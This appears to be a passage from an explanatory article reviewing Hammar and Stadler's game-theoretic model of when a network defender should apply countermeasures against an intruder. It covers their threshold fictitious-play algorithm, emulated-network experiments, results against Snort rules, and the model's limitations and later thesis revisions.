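Each adjustment in step 2 needs only two simulated games, however many thresholds there are. This technique, which James Spall published in 1992, is useful here because simulated rewards are noisy and there is no formula for their slope.

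The mixture in step 4 turns nearly deterministic rules into a randomised strategy. If the list contains thresholds of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the defender stops about a third of the time at a belief of 0.3 and two thirds of the time at 0.5. Averaging also prevents the players from cycling through best responses.

Hammar and Stadler cite a general result that fictitious play converges to an equilibrium, but that result assumes exact best responses. Hammar notes that the search in step 2 is guaranteed only to reach a local optimum, meaning thresholds that no small change would improve. The true best response also may not be a threshold strategy. The estimate of exploitability is therefore better evidence of success than the convergence result. In the 2022 version, Hammar and Stadler computed the best responses for that estimate with dynamic programming, which does not assume thresholds.

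### Measuring alerts on a copy of the network

T-FP needs the alert distributions $f(o\mid0)$ and $f(o\mid1)$ to simulate games. Hammar and Stadler estimated them on an emulated network built from software containers. The network had 31 devices, including web servers, databases and a gateway running Snort, and its external connections lost packets at realistic rates. About 20 new clients arrived in each 30-second step and used services at random.

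During an intrusion, the attacker ran one command per step, chosen at random from a list of 25. Eight scanned for open services or known flaws, nine guessed passwords, and eight exploited specific vulnerabilities, such as a flaw in the Bash command shell.

The emulation recorded hundreds of measurements at each step. Hammar and Stadler compared how much each one's distribution changed during an intrusion and chose the alert count because it changed the most. They collected data for 23,000 steps, or about eight days of network time, and fitted a smooth distribution to the counts in each state. Low counts were common with or without an intrusion, but very high ones occurred mainly during intrusions.

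They then ran T-FP four times with different random seeds, for 500 iterations each. After every iteration, they tested the current strategies in 500 simulated games and 5 games on the emulated network, where the chosen countermeasures actually changed firewall rules and blocked traffic. Each run took about 5 hours of simulation and 12 hours of emulation.

### Results

The learning curves levelled off after about 100 iterations. The estimated exploitability fell close to zero, and the strategies performed almost as well on the emulated network as in simulation.

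Hammar and Stadler compared the defence learned through self-play with two fixed rules. One used a countermeasure whenever there was any alert, and the other whenever Snort had dropped 100 data packets. They also compared it with an ideal defender who knew when the intrusion would begin. Both fixed rules did worse as the attacker learned, while the learned defence improved.

| Defence | Average length of intrusion | Ordinary traffic blocked | Attacker traffic blocked |
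|---|---|---|---|
| Learned strategy | 2 steps | Slightly more than the Snort rule | Most |
| Snort rule | 3 steps | Least | Less than the learned strategy |
| Act on any alert | Close to 0 | Most | Least |

Two steps last one minute and three last a minute and a half. The rule of acting on any alert keeps intrusions short by using up every countermeasure before an intrusion begins. It presumably blocks so little attacker traffic for the same reason, since there is hardly any to block.

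Snort is a fairly easy baseline to beat here, because the attacker in these tests adapts to the defence and the Snort rule cannot adapt in response. The rule also maps Snort's output to a sequence of seven countermeasures, a use Snort's designers did not intend. The result supports choosing a strategy that anticipates an adaptive attacker over this particular fixed rule, though the strategy places a modest burden on ordinary users. A carefully tuned fixed threshold on the alert count would have been a harder test.

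#### Comparison with other algorithms

T-FP converged much faster than neural fictitious self-play, which follows the same general procedure but represents strategies with neural networks and doesn't use thresholds. The comparison with HSVI is harder to interpret. Hammar and Stadler ran HSVI with code from one of its developers, and the gap between its bounds fell below 5 within an hour. They had expected this to take much longer, and they suggest that T-FP and HSVI converge similarly well.

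A gap of 5 is very wide in this game, though. If the defender uses all seven stops in the first seven steps, the defender loses a discounted total of 4.97 when the attacker stays out, and less if the attacker breaks in. The attacker can hold the defender to 0 or less by never breaking in. The value at the start therefore lies between −4.97 and 0, so simple arithmetic already gives bounds less than 5 apart. T-FP's target of 0.2 is demanding on the same scale, but its exploitability is only an estimate, whereas HSVI's bounds are guaranteed.

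### The most dangerous belief

Hammar and Stadler also used HSVI to plot the value of the game against the defender's belief. The curve is convex, as it must be in a one-sided game. Its maximum is 0, when the defender is certain of an intrusion, and it is lowest at a belief of about 0.25.

When the defender is certain that an intrusion is under way, the game's value is 0, because the defender will use its countermeasures and the intruder's best reply is to leave immediately. The defender never collects the reward of up to 20 from an intruder who plays well, but the reward still matters because it gives the intruder a reason to leave.

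Hammar and Stadler explain the lowest point by noting that the defender loses reward only by mistaking an intrusion for ordinary traffic or the reverse. The attacker therefore wants the defender to be uncertain, but with a belief somewhat below 0.5, because at 0.5 the defender may already be using its countermeasures. How much reward the defender loses from one mistake relative to the other probably matters too, as it did in the block-or-wait game.

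The figure of 0.25 is only a rough estimate, because the computation's approximation error of 4 is larger than the curve's whole range. A defender with one stop left can always use it immediately and lose at most 2, so the curve must lie between −2 and 0. The finding that the curves for one stop and seven stops are very close together is uncertain for the same reason. The useful result for a security team is the qualitative one that a defender can be worse off with a moderate suspicion than with a strong one.

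### How far the results reach

Hammar and Stadler called their model of the players "simplistic" because it covers when they act but not what they do. The attacker in the equilibrium chooses strategically when to enter and leave, but follows a random script once inside. They may try to exploit a server before scanning it, and they do not switch to quieter methods when the defender becomes suspicious. A real intruder who did switch would change $f(o\mid1)$, and the computed guarantee would no longer apply.

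The rewards are equally coarse. The defender loses 1 for each step of intrusion, whether the attacker is checking which machines respond or running code on a database server. The game ends when the attacker leaves, so the defender loses nothing for anything stolen or for later attacks. The defender loses only as much from blocking the gateway as from two steps of intrusion, however long customers stay locked out. A company that does its business through its website would want very different rewards, and these would change the thresholds.

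The model also simplifies by keeping the alert distributions the same however many countermeasures are in force. Four of the countermeasures drop traffic that triggers alerts, which could well change how many alerts appear afterwards. The similar results in simulation and emulation suggest that this simplification did not do much harm on the test network.

That similarity is the strongest practical evidence in the study, but it comes from the same emulated network that supplied the alert statistics, with the same 25 attack commands and the same kind of client traffic. The similarity shows that the simulator represents that network well. For safety reasons, Hammar and Stadler did not test the strategies on a live network. They planned to study whether strategies would work on networks with other layouts.

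The defender's strategy depends only on its belief and the number of stops left. The game with red and blue coins showed that such a rule can be unsafe. If the attacker departs from the strategy assumed in the belief, whether the learned strategy is safe depends on how the exploitability tests updated the belief.

### Revisions in the thesis, and later games

Hammar revised the analysis in the thesis, which he defended in December 2024. The solution is now a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. The attacker's thresholds are also simpler, because they apply directly to the defender's belief:

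$$\text{outside: wait}\iff b\ge\beta_{0,l},\qquad \text{inside: withdraw}\iff b\ge\beta_{1,l}.$$

The new proof assumes the defender uses a strict threshold $\alpha_l$. The defender will not act while the belief is below $\alpha_l$, so an intruder has no reason to leave, and $\beta_{1,l}$ is therefore at least $\alpha_l$.

The proof for an attacker who is still outside also assumes that the attacker always breaks in when the defender's belief is exactly 0. This is odd, because the game begins at that belief. Such an attacker breaks in at the first step, and a defender who knows their strategy is certain of an intrusion from the second step on. The attacker would do better to break in only some of the time, so that the defender stays unsure. The thesis also keeps the claim that the defender has a threshold best response to every attacker strategy, so the counterexample above still applies.

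Hammar refitted the alert distributions, again using 23,000 steps of data. The counts now range up to 22,000 instead of 9,000, and most fall below 5,000 instead of 1,000. Almost all of the roughly 241 million pairs of counts satisfy the condition on alerts. The main experimental conclusions did not change.

The thesis claims in its abstract to solve a previously unsolved problem by "demonstrating optimal security response against network intrusions on an IT infrastructure". For this game, "optimal" means close to an equilibrium of a three-state model, and the infrastructure is emulated. The demonstration still goes further than most earlier work on security games, which, according to Hammar, tested its strategies only on paper or in simulation.

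The next study in the thesis addresses the most obvious gap by letting the defender choose which countermeasure to use as well as when. It uses the game with public observations that Hammar and Stadler split into one small game per server. The attacker in this game cannot see which zone each server is in, so the defender can benefit from secretly moving servers, which the one-sided model rules out. The new game is also less cautious than the one-sided model, because it leaves out options available to an intruder who has obtained a map of the zones.

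The later work with adaptive conjectures again assumed that the attacker is fully informed, but no longer assumed that the defender knows the alert statistics in advance.
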